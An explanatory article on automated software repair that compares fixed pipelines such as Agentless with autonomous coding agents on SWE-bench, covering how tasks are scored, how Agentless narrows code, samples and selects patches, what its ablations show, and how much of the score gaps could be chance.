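# Fixed pipelines and autonomous agents in automated software repair: how much of the planning is the model's own?

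## What is repository repair, and what separates a pipeline from an agent?

Repository repair is the task of changing an existing software project to fix a reported problem. The report, called an issue, is usually a few paragraphs of ordinary prose in which a user describes what they did, what happened and what they expected. The project is a repository, a folder of code files and the record of every past change. A repair system receives the issue and a snapshot of the repository, and it returns a patch, a short file listing the lines to remove and add. Research papers mostly call the task "issue resolution", because some issues ask for new features.

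Researchers now give this work to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model only produces text, so it needs a human-written program to open files and run tests for it. That program and its prompts make up the scaffold, the human-written code and text that determine what the model sees, what it can do and when it runs. Scaffolds make a large difference to results. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on one set of 300 tasks ranged from 2.7% resolved with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. A score therefore always reflects both the model and the scaffold, and it is hard to determine how much each contributed.

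### How SWE-bench sets and scores the task

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *SWE-bench*. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website that hosts open-source code. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to a project. They kept the 11,407 that had been accepted, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests with and without each developer's fix, and dropped the pull request if the project would not install or if no test went from failing to passing. The remaining 2,294 became the benchmark.

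An invented bug illustrates the scoring. A shop's software exports its customer list as a comma-separated spreadsheet file, and a user complains that "Smith, Anna" takes up two columns. The cause is a helper function, `join_fields`, which joins values with commas but doesn't put quotation marks around them. Both the export code and the code that writes log messages call this helper.

Two groups of tests decide whether a patch has worked. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's real fix is in place. One might export the name "Smith, Anna" and check that it fills one column. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the real fix, and they check that a patch hasn't broken something that already worked. One might check the exact text of a log message. The scoring program restores the old code, adds the developer's tests, applies the candidate patch and runs both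 groups, and every test must pass. A patch that adds quotation marks inside `join_fields` would fix the export but break the log messages, so it would get no credit. The system under test has no access to any of these tests, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks on which its patch passes them all.

An average task comes with an issue of 195 words and a codebase of 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, while the typical reference fix changes around 15 lines in one function. Finding those lines is called localization, but the models of 2023 mostly failed to write the fix even when they were shown where it belonged. Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to pick files, gave them to a model and asked for a patch in one go. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It resolved 4.8% when they gave it exactly the files that the real fix had edited, and 5.9% when they trimmed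 those files to the edited lines and those around them.

Running all 2,294 tasks is expensive, so most comparisons use a subset, such as the 300-task Lite. According to the SWE-bench website, Lite excludes tasks whose issue is shorter than 40 words or contains images or outside links. It also excludes tasks whose fix creates or deletes files, touches more than one file or changes more than three separate blocks of lines. Every Lite task therefore has a known fix inside a single existing file, which narrows the search compared with ordinary maintenance.

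OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released Verified, a set of 500 tasks, in August 2024. They hired 93 professional developers to check 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each, and removed a task if any one of the three found the issue too vague or the tests unfair to valid solutions. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks checked. The developers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced developer. They put 196 of the final 500 at under 15 minutes and only 45 at over an hour.

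### One bug, two designs

In a fixed pipeline, people write the order of the steps into the program, and the program calls the model at set points. For the comma bug, a simple pipeline would give the model the issue and a list of the repository's files, and ask which files look relevant. The model names `export.py` and `text.py`. The program pastes both files into a new prompt that requests a patch, and sends that prompt ten times. It runs the project's existing tests on all ten patches, discards those that break the log messages and submits the most common of the rest.

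```
files   = model("Which files matter?", issue, file_list)
patches = ten answers from model("Write a patch", issue, contents of files)
good    = the patches that pass the existing tests
submit the most common patch in good
```

The model picked the files and wrote every patch, but it never chose the next step. The test results went only to the program, so the model never received evidence that some of its patches had spoiled the logs.

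An agent gets the same issue and a command line. The model searches the code for "csv" and reads the results. It opens `export.py`, notices the call to `join_fields` and opens `text.py`. It adds quotation marks in the helper and runs the tests, and a log test fails. The model reads the error, undoes the edit, puts the quotation marks in `export.py` instead, runs the tests again and submits. No one specified this sequence in advance. A second run on the same bug might take a different route, or get stuck in the logging code and never fix the bug.

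```
history = [instructions, issue]
repeat:
    action = model(history)             # the model picks the next step
    if action is "submit": stop
    result = run(action)                # the scaffold carries it out
    history = history + [action, result]
    if the budget is spent: stop
submit the repository as it now stands
```

The most important line adds the result to the history, which lets each choice depend on how the last one turned out. Real systems stay close to this sketch. mini-SWE-agent, the bare-bones agent that the SWE-bench team uses to compare models, appends each step to the messages for the next one and does nothing else with the history. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compares two everyday programming tools, Codex CLI and OpenCode, with a much smaller research prototype. All three run a plain loop in which the model selects each next tool.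 This is usually called a ReAct loop, from "reasoning" and "acting".

If one or two of the pipeline's ten patches happened to put the quotation marks in `export.py`, and the tests rejected the others, both designs would submit the same patch and get the same score, so the score doesn't show how a system arrived at its patch.

*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of 242 studies, distinguishes pipelines, in which human designers fix the control flow in advance, from agents, in which the model chooses the next action based on feedback. Anthropic's 2024 guide for developers draws the same distinction but calls pipelines "workflows". Both sources also use "agentic" to cover both designs, and *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) notes that agent-based approaches have no fixed definition. The narrow sense is the useful one for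 a question about planning. In that sense, an agent is a model that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, and decides when to stop.

### The first open agents, and why the line is one of degree

Cognition's Devin, a commercial "AI software engineer", prompted a rush of open-source work in 2024. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave the model purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and let it use them in a loop. *AutoCodeRover* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) had the model look up classes and functions by name until it judged that it understood the bug, then passed the model's findings to a separate patch-writing step. OpenDevin, later renamed *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), offered the widest range of actions: any shell command, any Python code, and a web browser.

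All three systems count as agents in most of the literature, but people made many of the decisions in each. It helps to ask whether people or the model made four specific decisions.

| | Simple pipeline | AutoCodeRover | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | People | People fix two stages; the model orders the searches inside the first | The model |
| Tools | None for the model to choose | Seven search functions, written by people | Special commands, written by people, plus the ordinary Linux shell |
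| Number of attempts | People | People cap the retries when a patch is malformed | The model revises as often as the budget allows |
| Stopping point | After the last step | The model ends the search; the program ends the rest | The model, or the program once a run has cost $4 |

AutoCodeRover sits in the middle. Its first stage is a small agent, and the stages themselves form a pipeline.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues show that SWE-agent's designers contributed much to its results, though it looks like the purest agent of the three. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 18.00% of Lite. The same model in a similar loop with only a standard Linux shell resolved 11.00%, so a good part of the score came from better tools. With a search tool that showed results one at a time, the rate fell to 12.0%, below the 15.7% it reached with no special search command. The model tended to call "next"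 until it had seen every match, which could use up the whole budget. The model chose those steps, but the tool's designers had made them the easy ones to choose. Removing a worked demonstration from the prompt lowered the rate only slightly, to 16.3%, and some of the demonstration's benefit may have come from teaching the commands more than from supplying a strategy.

Later systems mix the designs even more freely. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, places them along continuous scales. Their control ranges from fixed pipelines to tree search, in which the program explores many sequences of actions and returns to the promising ones, and their number of tools ranges from 0 to 37. Eleven of the 13 combine several control patterns, such as a ReAct loop inside a cycle of generating, testing and repairing. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue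 Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that many leading systems impose a high-level process and let the model search, call tools and revise within it. So "pipeline" and "agent" are best read as the two ends of a scale, and the order of steps matters most for planning.

This mixing makes scores hard to interpret. To measure how the model's freedom to choose affects scores, researchers would change only the control loop and keep the model and tools the same. *Inside the Scaffold* calls for such experiments, on the grounds that current benchmark comparisons cannot separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model and its settings.

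The early comparisons fell well short of this. Yang and colleagues reported that SWE-agent resolved 18.00% of Lite, while the same model resolved 2.67% with one keyword search and a single call, at roughly a thirteenth of the cost. That baseline, which ran no tests, is about the weakest pipeline anyone could build, so its score is little guide to how a carefully designed one would do, although it was natural to credit the difference to the model's freedom to look around, act and revise.

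Xia and colleagues asked, "Do we really have to employ complex autonomous software agents?" They built Agentless, a fixed pipeline that locates the fault, writes candidate patches and checks them, always in that order. They reported that it had a higher resolve rate on SWE-bench Lite than any open-source agent had reached.

A second question is how much planning the agents' success showed. This matters beyond software because many arguments about the risks of advanced AI concern systems that make and carry out their own plans. In Agentless, people did the planning once, in advance, for every bug. If that single plan resolves as many issues as a model that chooses its own steps each time, a high resolve rate is weak evidence that the model planned well. The model may have planned well on tasks where doing so gained it little, or it may have mostly followed the routine that any programmer would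 have written down for it.

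## How does the Agentless pipeline fix a bug?

Agentless narrows the repository down to a few short stretches of code, has the model write 40 candidate patches for them, and picks one patch by running tests and counting votes. Xia and colleagues built it from existing techniques and say that none of these is revolutionary on its own.

Agentless keeps the model out of the planning because its designers doubted that the models of 2024 were good at it. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns over a single issue, with many possible actions at each turn, and they thought it could easily get confused and search the wrong code. They also thought that models were bad at noticing when information was wrong. For example, many agents begin by writing a test that reproduces the bug, and a faulty test can affect everything they do afterwards. When a 40-turn run fails, it is also hard to find the turn where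 it went wrong.

In Agentless, the plan is a list of commands. The researchers publish their code as OpenAutoCoder, and its guide, *Agentless experiments on SWE-Bench*, gives the commands in order. Each command saves its results to a file that a later command reads. Before the run, a person sets the important numbers in the command options, such as how many files to keep and how many patches to write. The settings below are from the October 2024 version, which used GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

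### Narrowing the repository to 200 lines

The program first writes out the repository as an indented tree of folder and file names, without any of the code. For the shop project with the comma bug, the tree might look like this:

```
shop/
    reports/
        export.py
        log.py
    utils/
        dates.py
        text.py
tests/
    test_export.py
    test_log.py
```

The program puts the file tree and the issue into a prompt, and the model replies with a ranked list of the files that most likely need a change. At this point the model has seen the files' names but not their contents. The issue is about an export, so `export.py` is an easy guess, but nothing in the name `text.py` points to the faulty helper function in that file.

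A separate search looks at the code itself. First, GPT-4o gets the tree again and lists the folders that have nothing to do with the issue, so that the program can skip them. A smaller model then turns pieces of the remaining text, and the issue, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts about similar things. The program ranks files by how close their embeddings are to the issue's, merges this ranking with the one from the prompt, and keeps three files.

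Xia and colleagues checked how often this step kept the right file. The model's own ranking included it in 78.67% of the Lite tasks, the embedding search in 70.33%, and the merged list in 81.67%. The model did better working from file names than the embedding search did working from the code, though each found some files that the other missed. Without the filter that skips irrelevant folders, the embedding search found the right file in 67.67% of tasks and cost slightly more.

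Three whole files come to about 3,400 lines, so the next step shortens them. The program reduces each file to a skeleton, which keeps the first line of every class and function along with some comments, and leaves out the code inside the functions:

```
# export.py
def export_customers(customers, path):
    ...

# text.py
def join_fields(values):
    ...
def strip_accents(text):
    ...
```

The model reads all three skeletons in one prompt and names the classes and functions that need a closer look. The program then gives it the full code of only those parts, and the model names the places to edit, as line numbers, functions or classes. The model does this last task four times, with a setting that adds some randomness to its answers, so the four sets of edit locations can differ. For the comma bug, two of the sets might point to `join_fields` and the other two to the line in `export_customers`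 that calls it.

The table below shows the narrowing on Lite. A location counts as kept if the remaining code includes the places the developer's fix changed.

| Code that remains | Average lines | Tasks with the true location kept | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three files | 3,424 | 81.67% | $0.06 |
| Classes and functions | 698 | 58.33% | $0.02 |
| Edit locations, in each of the four sets | 165 to 213 | 48.33% to 49.67% | $0.07 for all four |

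In a codebase of average size for SWE-bench, each final set contains roughly one in every 2,000 lines, and it includes the right place about half the time. Most of the loss comes at the skeleton step, where the model picks out functions without seeing the code inside them. No later step can restore code that Agentless has dropped, whereas an agent that finds nothing useful in one file can open another. The task can still succeed, because a patch can sometimes fix a bug from a different place than the developer chose.

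Giving the model more code made it miss the true location more often. When Xia and colleagues showed it the complete files instead of the skeletons, it kept the true location in 53.67% of tasks, down from 58.33%, and the step cost $0.15, up from $0.02. Going straight from the three files to the edit locations kept the true location in 47.00% of tasks, compared with 50.67% for the three-step route when the model gave only its single most likely answer. They attribute this to GPT-4o handling long prompts poorly.

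Agentless narrows the search partly to work around the model's difficulty with long prompts. Its designers chose the order of the search, from files to functions to lines, as well as the amount of text in each prompt and the number of files to keep. The model made every judgment about which code was relevant. A model that handled long prompts better would presumably gain less from these limits, even if it still had to find the same lines.

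### Writing 40 patches

For each of the four sets of edit locations, the program copies the code at those locations, plus ten lines on either side, into a prompt with the issue. The model writes ten patches for each set. It writes one by greedy decoding, which means always producing the word it rates as most likely, and the other nine by random sampling. It writes each of the 40 patches without seeing the others.

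The model doesn't rewrite the whole excerpt. It answers with a Search/Replace edit, a format that the researchers took from an open-source programming assistant called Aider. The edit quotes the lines to change and then gives the new lines. An edit for the comma bug could be:

```
file:     export.py
search:   line = join_fields(customer.values())
replace:  line = join_fields(['"' + v + '"' for v in customer.values()])
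```

The program looks for the search text in the file and swaps in the replacement. A short edit costs less than a full rewrite, because model companies charge by the amount of text, and it gives the model fewer chances to garble code that should not change.

Agentless fixed more bugs when Xia and colleagues kept the four sets of locations separate. With ten patches from each set, it fixed 96 of the 300 Lite tasks. It fixed 88 when they used only the set from greedy decoding, and 85 when they merged the four sets and drew all 40 patches from the result. The merged set included the true location in 56.33% of tasks, more than any other option, but it was also longer, at 342 lines on average.

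With four patches in total, one from each set, the pipeline fixed 80 tasks. Generating more patches raised that number until it levelled off at around 40 patches, because the pipeline picks its final patch by vote, and by then a few extra patches can rarely change which one wins.

### Choosing one patch to submit

The rest of the pipeline decides which of the 40 patches to submit, using two kinds of tests and then the vote.

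Regression tests are existing project tests that pass on the unmodified code. The program runs the project's whole test suite to list them. The model then removes from this list any tests that shouldn't count, since a correct fix sometimes has to change behaviour that an old test checks for. The program runs the remaining tests on all 40 patches and keeps the patches with the fewest failures. OpenAutoCoder notes that this step doesn't use the benchmark's list of pass-to-pass tests.

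Regression tests can only catch damage, and a patch that changes nothing would pass them all. To check whether a patch fixes the reported problem, the pipeline needs a new test, and the model has to write it from the issue. For the comma bug it might write this:

```
export_customers([Customer("Smith, Anna")], "out.csv")
row = next(csv.reader(open("out.csv")))
if row == ["Smith, Anna"]:
    print("Issue resolved")
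else:
    print("Issue reproduced")
```

The model writes 40 candidate tests of this kind for each issue. The program runs them on the old code and discards any that don't print "Issue reproduced", because a test that can't detect the bug in the broken code can't be used to judge repairs. It then picks the most common of the remaining tests as the single reproduction test and runs it on the patches.

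The whole selection fits in a few lines:

```
best = the patches that fail the fewest regression tests
if any patch in best passes the reproduction test:
    best = the patches in best that pass it
submit the most common patch in best
```

To find the most common patch, the program has to identify which patches are the same. It parses the code before and after each patch into a syntax tree, a representation of the code's structure that ignores spacing and comments. It then turns both trees back into text in a standard layout, removes the documentation strings and compares the results. Patches that differ only in comments or line breaks count as the same patch, so the program adds their votes together. But patches that do the same thing with different variable names still count as different, so the vote can split between equally good answers.

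Suppose the 40 patches for the comma bug fall into three groups:

| Patch | Copies | Regression tests | Reproduction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotation marks inside `join_fields` | 20 | Fails the log test | Passes |
| Turn commas in names into semicolons in `export.py` | 12 | Passes | Fails |
| Add quotation marks in `export.py` | 8 | Passes | Passes |

With a plain vote, the program would submit the patch to `join_fields`, which breaks the log messages. With regression tests, it drops the 20 `join_fields` patches, but then the semicolon patch wins by 12 votes to 8. That patch breaks no existing test but corrupts the customer's name. Only the reproduction test removes it, so the program submits the correct patch even though the model wrote it least often.

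GPT-4o wrote all the patches and new tests in this example. People decided that the project's tests should run before the vote and that a new test must first fail on the old code. They also decided what to do if no patch passes the new test. GPT-4o never receives the test results, so it can't revise a patch.

### How much the selection adds

Xia and colleagues ran ablations, in which they switched off parts of the system to see what each part contributes. To test the selection steps, they chose from the same patches in different ways.

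| How the program chooses | Lite tasks fixed, of 300 | Added cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote alone | 77 | $0.00 |
| Vote after regression tests | 81 | $0.01 |
| Vote after regression and reproduction tests | 96 | $0.25 |
| A perfect choice among the 40 patches | 126 | Not possible in practice |

The last row shows the number of tasks for which at least one of the 40 patches passes the benchmark's hidden tests. The share of such tasks, called pass@40, is 42%. A real system could not select patches this way because it would not have the hidden tests.

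Better selection raised the number of fixes from 77 to 96, an increase of a quarter. GPT-4o's skill at writing patches can't explain the rise, because the program chose from the same patches each time. Still better selection could have fixed 30 more tasks, for which the model had written a patch that would have passed but the program submitted a different one.

The regression tests added only four tasks, a gain small enough that it could be partly luck, although they also added four in the July version of the pipeline, from 78 to 82. The reproduction tests added 15, which is surprising given their low quality. The pipeline found a reproduction test for 213 of the 300 issues, but when the researchers ran these tests on the developers' real fixes, only 94 passed, so the other 119 would have failed a correct fix.

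Xia and colleagues attribute much of this to vague issues, which don't always contain enough information to write a correct test. In the shop example, the model might write a test that requires quotation marks around every value in the file. If the developer's fix adds them only around values that contain a comma, the fix would fail the test, even though both kinds of file open correctly in a spreadsheet program.

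Tests that are wrong more often than right can still improve the results, partly because of the `if` line in the selection code. A faulty test will often reject every patch, and the program then ignores it and falls back on the regression tests and the vote. The model also writes its patches without seeing the test, so it can't spoil a good patch by trying to satisfy a bad test. An agent that relied on the same test might keep editing a correct fix until the test passed, which is the kind of failure the researchers had worried about. Faulty tests can still do harm in Agentless when they accept a wrong patch and reject the right one, and the 15 extra fixes are the net gain after any such losses.

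Most of the benefit of reproduction tests came from the first candidate the model wrote for each issue. With one candidate per issue, the pipeline had a test for 100 issues and fixed 90 tasks, nine more than without reproduction tests. Raising the number of candidates to 40 more than doubled the number of issues with a test but added only six fixes. The number of tests that the developer's real fix passed hardly grew after the first five candidates.

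People deserve only part of the credit for the 19 fixes gained by adding testing to the vote. They designed the routine, but GPT-4o wrote the reproduction tests, and a model that wrote worse tests would gain less from the same routine. The ablation also doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have followed a similar routine without being told to. Finding out would require giving the model the same tools and letting it decide whether to write a test, when to run it and whether to rely on the result.

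The pipeline also did fairly well without patch selection. In the July version, submitting a single greedy patch straight after localization, with no vote and no tests, fixed 70 of the 300 tasks at $0.11 each. The full July pipeline fixed 82, so Agentless could make most of its fixes by showing a capable model the right 200 or so lines and asking once. The keyword-search baseline from the SWE-agent comparison, which used GPT-4, had resolved only eight. The narrowing steps were the only help the scaffold gave the single patch, but they can't explain the whole difference, because Agentless used GPT-4o, a newer model.

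### Costs and versions

The October pipeline cost $0.70 per issue, including $0.15 for finding the code, $0.29 for writing the 40 patches and $0.25 for writing the reproduction tests. More than three quarters of the money therefore went on generating candidate patches and tests, nearly all of which were discarded. Narrowing down the code made this affordable, because each of those prompts contained a short excerpt instead of whole files.

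Reported scores for Agentless differ because the pipeline changed. The first version, from July 2024, had two phases, localization and repair, and the repair phase included the regression tests and the vote. It had no embedding search or reproduction tests. It combined its four sets of edit locations into two and generated 21 patches from each, or 42 in all. It fixed 82 of the 300 Lite tasks (27.33%) at $0.34 per issue.

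The October version made testing and selection a third phase, called patch validation, and fixed 96 tasks (32.00%). The reproduction tests seem to account for the whole improvement. Without them, the October version fixed 81 tasks, one fewer than the July version, despite its better file search and four separate sets of locations.

The abstract for the paper's presentation at FSE 2025, a software engineering conference, gives slightly different numbers again, with 98 fixes (32.67%) at $0.68 per issue. A footnote in the October paper probably explains the two additional fixes, since it reports 98 fixes when the pipeline uses the benchmark's list of regression tests instead of the list the model selects. The benchmark's list depends on the developer's real fix, so it contains a little information about the answer. Someone with a new bug wouldn't have such a list, so 96 is the fairer number.

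Changing the model improved Agentless more than changing its steps did. With GPT-4o, the October version resolved 32.00% of Lite and 38.80% of Verified. In December 2024, Xia and colleagues announced that Agentless with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 40.7% and 50.8%. If the steps stayed the same, the new model added almost nine percentage points on Lite, while the redesign between July and October had added fewer than five.

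Soren Dunn, one of the four researchers behind Agentless, later built a much shorter pipeline that finds the code by retrieval alone and doesn't need to run the project. *Agentless Lite* (sorendunn, 2025) reported 32.33% on SWE-bench Lite at $0.21 per issue, about the same score as the October version but without the tests that had seemed so valuable there. Stronger models than GPT-4o were available by February 2025, though, so a better model may have made up for the missing steps. On SWE-bench Multimodal, a related benchmark whose issues include images, the short pipeline resolved 25.34%, about six times as much as the original Agentless.

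The group has since moved towards the other design as well. Besides Agentless, OpenAutoCoder lists one other project on GitHub, an agent called Live-SWE-agent.

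## Did the pipeline really match the agents of 2024?

With GPT-4o, Agentless did better than every open-source agent of its time on SWE-bench Lite, but several commercial systems scored higher. Xia and colleagues compared the October 2024 version with 26 agent-based systems, taking those systems' scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard or the developers' reports. Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 tasks (32.00%) and came ninth. The eight systems above it were all closed-source. CodeStory's Aide came first with 129 tasks (43.00%).

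Aide used both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and several other companies didn't say which models they used, so part of their lead may come from better models. Comparing only systems that ran on GPT-4o gives a better idea of what the scaffolds contributed.

### GPT-4o in six scaffolds

The table below shows six systems that used GPT-4o on Lite. The "right functions" column gives the share of tasks on which the submitted patch edited every function that the developer's fix edited.

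| System | Code released | Tasks fixed, of 300 | Right functions | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentatBot | No | 114 (38.00%) | 53.3% | Not reported |
| Agentless | Yes | 96 (32.00%) | 52.0% | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | Yes | 92 (30.67%) | 52.3% | Not reported |
| SIMA | No | 83 (27.67%) | 54.0% | $0.82 |
| Moatless | Yes | 74 (24.67%) | 52.0% | $0.14 |
| SWE-agent | Yes | 55 (18.33%) | 42.3% | $2.53 |

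Agentless fixed 41 more tasks than SWE-agent, which leaves more decisions to the model than the other open systems here. Agentless fixed only four more than AutoCodeRover-v2, an update of the system that puts a small searching agent inside a fixed sequence of stages. The results were similar on Verified, where Agentless resolved 194 of the 500 tasks (38.80%), AutoCodeRover-v2 resolved 192 (38.40%) and SWE-agent resolved 116 (23.20%). The pipeline clearly beat a full agent and roughly tied with a mixed design.

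SWE-agent may have been a poor fit for GPT-4o. It fixed 55 tasks with that model, only one more than with GPT-4 Turbo, the older model its developers had mainly tested it with. Xia and colleagues developed Agentless with GPT-4o, so they could adjust its prompts and settings to that model. SWE-agent fixed 69 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still far fewer than Agentless fixed with GPT-4o.

SWE-agent also cost more than three times as much per issue as Agentless. It used about 498,000 tokens (word fragments), while Agentless used about 78,000 for all its patches and tests. An agent's cost grows quickly because the scaffold sends the whole history back to the model at every step. But Moatless, an agent in which the model calls code-search tools, fixed about three quarters as many tasks as Agentless at a fifth of the cost.

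Xia and colleagues also included the simplest kind of pipeline, a keyword search followed by a single request for a patch. Its best result was 13 tasks solved (4.33%) with Claude 3 Opus, at a cost of $0.25 per issue. They list no result for it with GPT-4o, so the difference in models may explain some of the gap between its 13 tasks and Agentless's 96. Still, that gap is larger than the one between Agentless and any agent in the table.

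Agentless also stayed in ninth place when the researchers removed 51 tasks whose issues contained the exact fix, suggested a wrong one or left out necessary information. It resolved 84 of the remaining 249 (33.73%). But of the 96 tasks it resolved in the full set, only two were ones that no open-source agent had fixed.

### Forty patches against one run

Agentless writes 40 patches per issue and uses tests and a vote to choose one, whereas an ordinary agent run ends with a single patch. This difference could explain much of the pipeline's lead over the open agents.

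The "right functions" column supports this explanation. Moatless and Agentless both edited the right functions 52.0% of the time, but Agentless fixed 22 more tasks. AutoCodeRover-v2, SIMA and MentatBot were within about two percentage points of them, and only SWE-agent was far behind. The measure is imperfect, but most of these systems seem to have found the code about equally well, so their scores must differ mainly because of how they wrote and chose their patches.

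The ablation results support this. When Agentless chose among its 40 patches by vote alone, without running tests, it fixed 77 tasks, close to Moatless's 74. The July version fixed 70 with a single patch per task. With either score, Agentless still beats SWE-agent but falls well behind AutoCodeRover-v2.

However, an agent run is more than a single guess, because SWE-agent can revise its patch several times during the run. Which comparison is fair depends on what the researchers hold equal. If each system had a budget of $0.70 per issue, that would cover little more than a quarter of an average SWE-agent run, whereas letting each submit 40 candidates would bring SWE-agent's cost to about $100 per issue.

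Some of the competing systems made several attempts too. SWE-bench describes its Verified leaderboard as a mixture of simple agent loops, retrieval systems and "multi-rollout" systems, which run an agent several times and choose among the results. A developer could use the tests and vote from Agentless to choose among any agent's patches, because the selection program only needs a set of finished patches.

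A cleaner experiment would run SWE-agent several times with GPT-4o, choose among its patches with the same tests, and plot the number of fixes against the money spent. The published scores show that a fixed sequence of steps with many samples could beat one run of a full agent at lower cost, but not that it would still win if the agent could sample and select in the same way.

### What the closed systems add

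MentatBot is the best evidence that the pipeline did not match the agents. It fixed 18 more tasks than Agentless, and both used GPT-4o. If MentatBot's model chose its own steps, this suggests that a good agent could already beat the pipeline in 2024.

But nobody outside the company could check this. Xia and colleagues note that most developers of closed systems released only their final patches, not the records of each action and its result (trajectories), so outsiders could not see how many attempts a system had made or whether the model or its developers had chosen the steps. MentatBot did have an explicit stage for writing tests, so its developers had planned at least part of the routine.

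Some of the higher-ranked systems also borrowed from Agentless. Isoform, a commercial tool built on an earlier version of Agentless, fixed 105 tasks (35.00%) with about 42,000 tokens per issue, roughly half as many as Agentless used. ByteDance's MarsCode fixed 118 (39.33%), and its method for sampling and choosing patches drew partly on Agentless. RepoGraph, an open-source project, extended Agentless with a map of the connections within the repository and fixed 89 tasks with GPT-4o, seven more than the July pipeline fixed alone.

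So at least two of the eight systems above Agentless drew on it, and their scores can't count simply as wins for agents. The leaderboard shows that a better system was possible in 2024, but it's unclear whether that system would have given the model more freedom.

### A closer match with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

A second comparison came from Anthropic's test of its new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The test used a deliberately simple agent, built on SWE-agent's code, that gave "as much control as possible to the language model itself". The model had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The prompt suggested an approach, but the model could depart from it, and a run continued until the model decided it was finished or filled its context window.

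This agent resolved 245 of the 500 Verified tasks (49.0%). Xia and colleagues then reported that the Agentless pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 254 (50.8%), nine more than the agent.

A lead that small could easily be luck. The 500 tasks are a sample of the many issues that a repair system might face, and a different 500 would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary between such samples. It depends on the resolve rate, *p*, and the number of tasks, *n*:

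```
standard error of one score = sqrt(p × (1 - p) / n)
                            = sqrt(0.5 × 0.5 / 500)  ≈ 2.24 points

standard error of the gap   = sqrt(2.24² + 2.24²)    ≈ 3.2 points

95% margin for the gap      ≈ 2 × 3.2                ≈ 6 points

observed gap                = 50.8 - 49.0            = 1.8 points
```

If the two systems were equally good, a gap of up to about six points would not be unusual by chance, and the observed gap is less than a third of that.

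This calculation assumes the scores came from two separate sets of tasks, but both systems attempted the same 500. A stricter version ignores the tasks that both solved or both failed. If Agentless alone solved *b* tasks and the agent alone solved *c*, then *b* − *c* is 9, with a standard error of roughly the square root of *b* + *c*. For the lead to be about twice its standard error, *b* + *c* could be no more than about 20. The two systems would then have to get the same result on at least about 480 of the 500 tasks, which seems unlikely for such different designs.

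Another agent with the new Claude model scored slightly higher than the pipeline. Neubig and Wang, in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*, report 53% on Verified and 41.7% on Lite, against 50.8% and 40.7% for Agentless. Both gaps are also well within the margin.

This second agent was also very similar to Anthropic's. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Ganhotra, 2024) compared the two and found that OpenHands had kept Anthropic's prompt and added a system message, which gives the model standing instructions before the task. Anthropic hadn't disclosed whether it used one. The two agents scored 49% and 53%, so they were further apart than either was from Agentless. Differences this small are therefore weak evidence for choosing between a pipeline and an agent.

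For the GPT-4o results on Lite, with 300 tasks and scores near 32%, the same formula gives a margin of about seven and a half points, or 22 tasks, for the gap between two systems. The pipeline's four-task lead over AutoCodeRover-v2 is well within that margin, and MentatBot's 18-task lead over the pipeline could also be chance. The pipeline's lead over Moatless is about equal to the margin, and only its 41-task lead over SWE-agent is clearly larger. These limits are rough, because a task-by-task comparison would usually give a narrower margin.

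Faulty tests and training on the solutions make SWE-bench Verified scores a poor measure of how well a system would repair new bugs. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen from the tasks that models often failed, and reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct patches. It also found that models had trained on some of the solutions. These problems are less serious for the comparison between Agentless and Anthropic's agent, because both systems used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and faced the same tests.

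### Were the faults in agents, or in the models of 2024?

Xia and colleagues doubted that models could manage long runs or notice their own mistakes, and they also argued that agents misused their tools. The argument about tools is partly about design, because people have to define the exact form of each request that the scaffold turns into a real action. A confusing definition leads to failed requests, which cost money and leave the model with worse information for its next choice. The scaffold also did little to check whether an action was sensible before carrying it out.

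Xia and colleagues supported this diagnosis mainly with final scores, which can't show where a run went wrong. They also found that most of the earlier systems did worse on issues that included code to trigger the bug. These issues should have suited agents, since many begin by trying to reproduce the bug. Agentless and MentatBot, which both had a set stage for writing tests, did well on them. This fits the view that agents made poor use of the evidence they collected, although there could be other reasons.

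Results with the new Claude model suggest that the weaknesses were not inherent to agents:

| Model on Verified | Agentless | Full agent | Pipeline's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 15.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 50.8% | 49.0% (Anthropic's agent) | 1.8 points |

The pipeline gained 12 points and the agent almost 26. A better model should not have helped the agent so much if long runs were a hopeless way to fix bugs. Anthropic reports that the updated model corrected itself more often than older ones and tried several solutions instead of repeating the same mistake. Some runs took more than 100 turns, far beyond the 30 or 40 that had worried Xia and colleagues. Anthropic was describing its own product and gives no counts of these self-corrections, but the scores fit its description.

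The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the model, because Anthropic had also changed the tools. After seeing models lose track of which folder they were in, its engineers made the editing tool require a full file path. To prevent other failures, they made it replace a piece of text only if exactly one place in the file matched, and return an error message otherwise. Running the new model in the old SWE-agent scaffold, and GPT-4o in Anthropic's, would show how much each change contributed.

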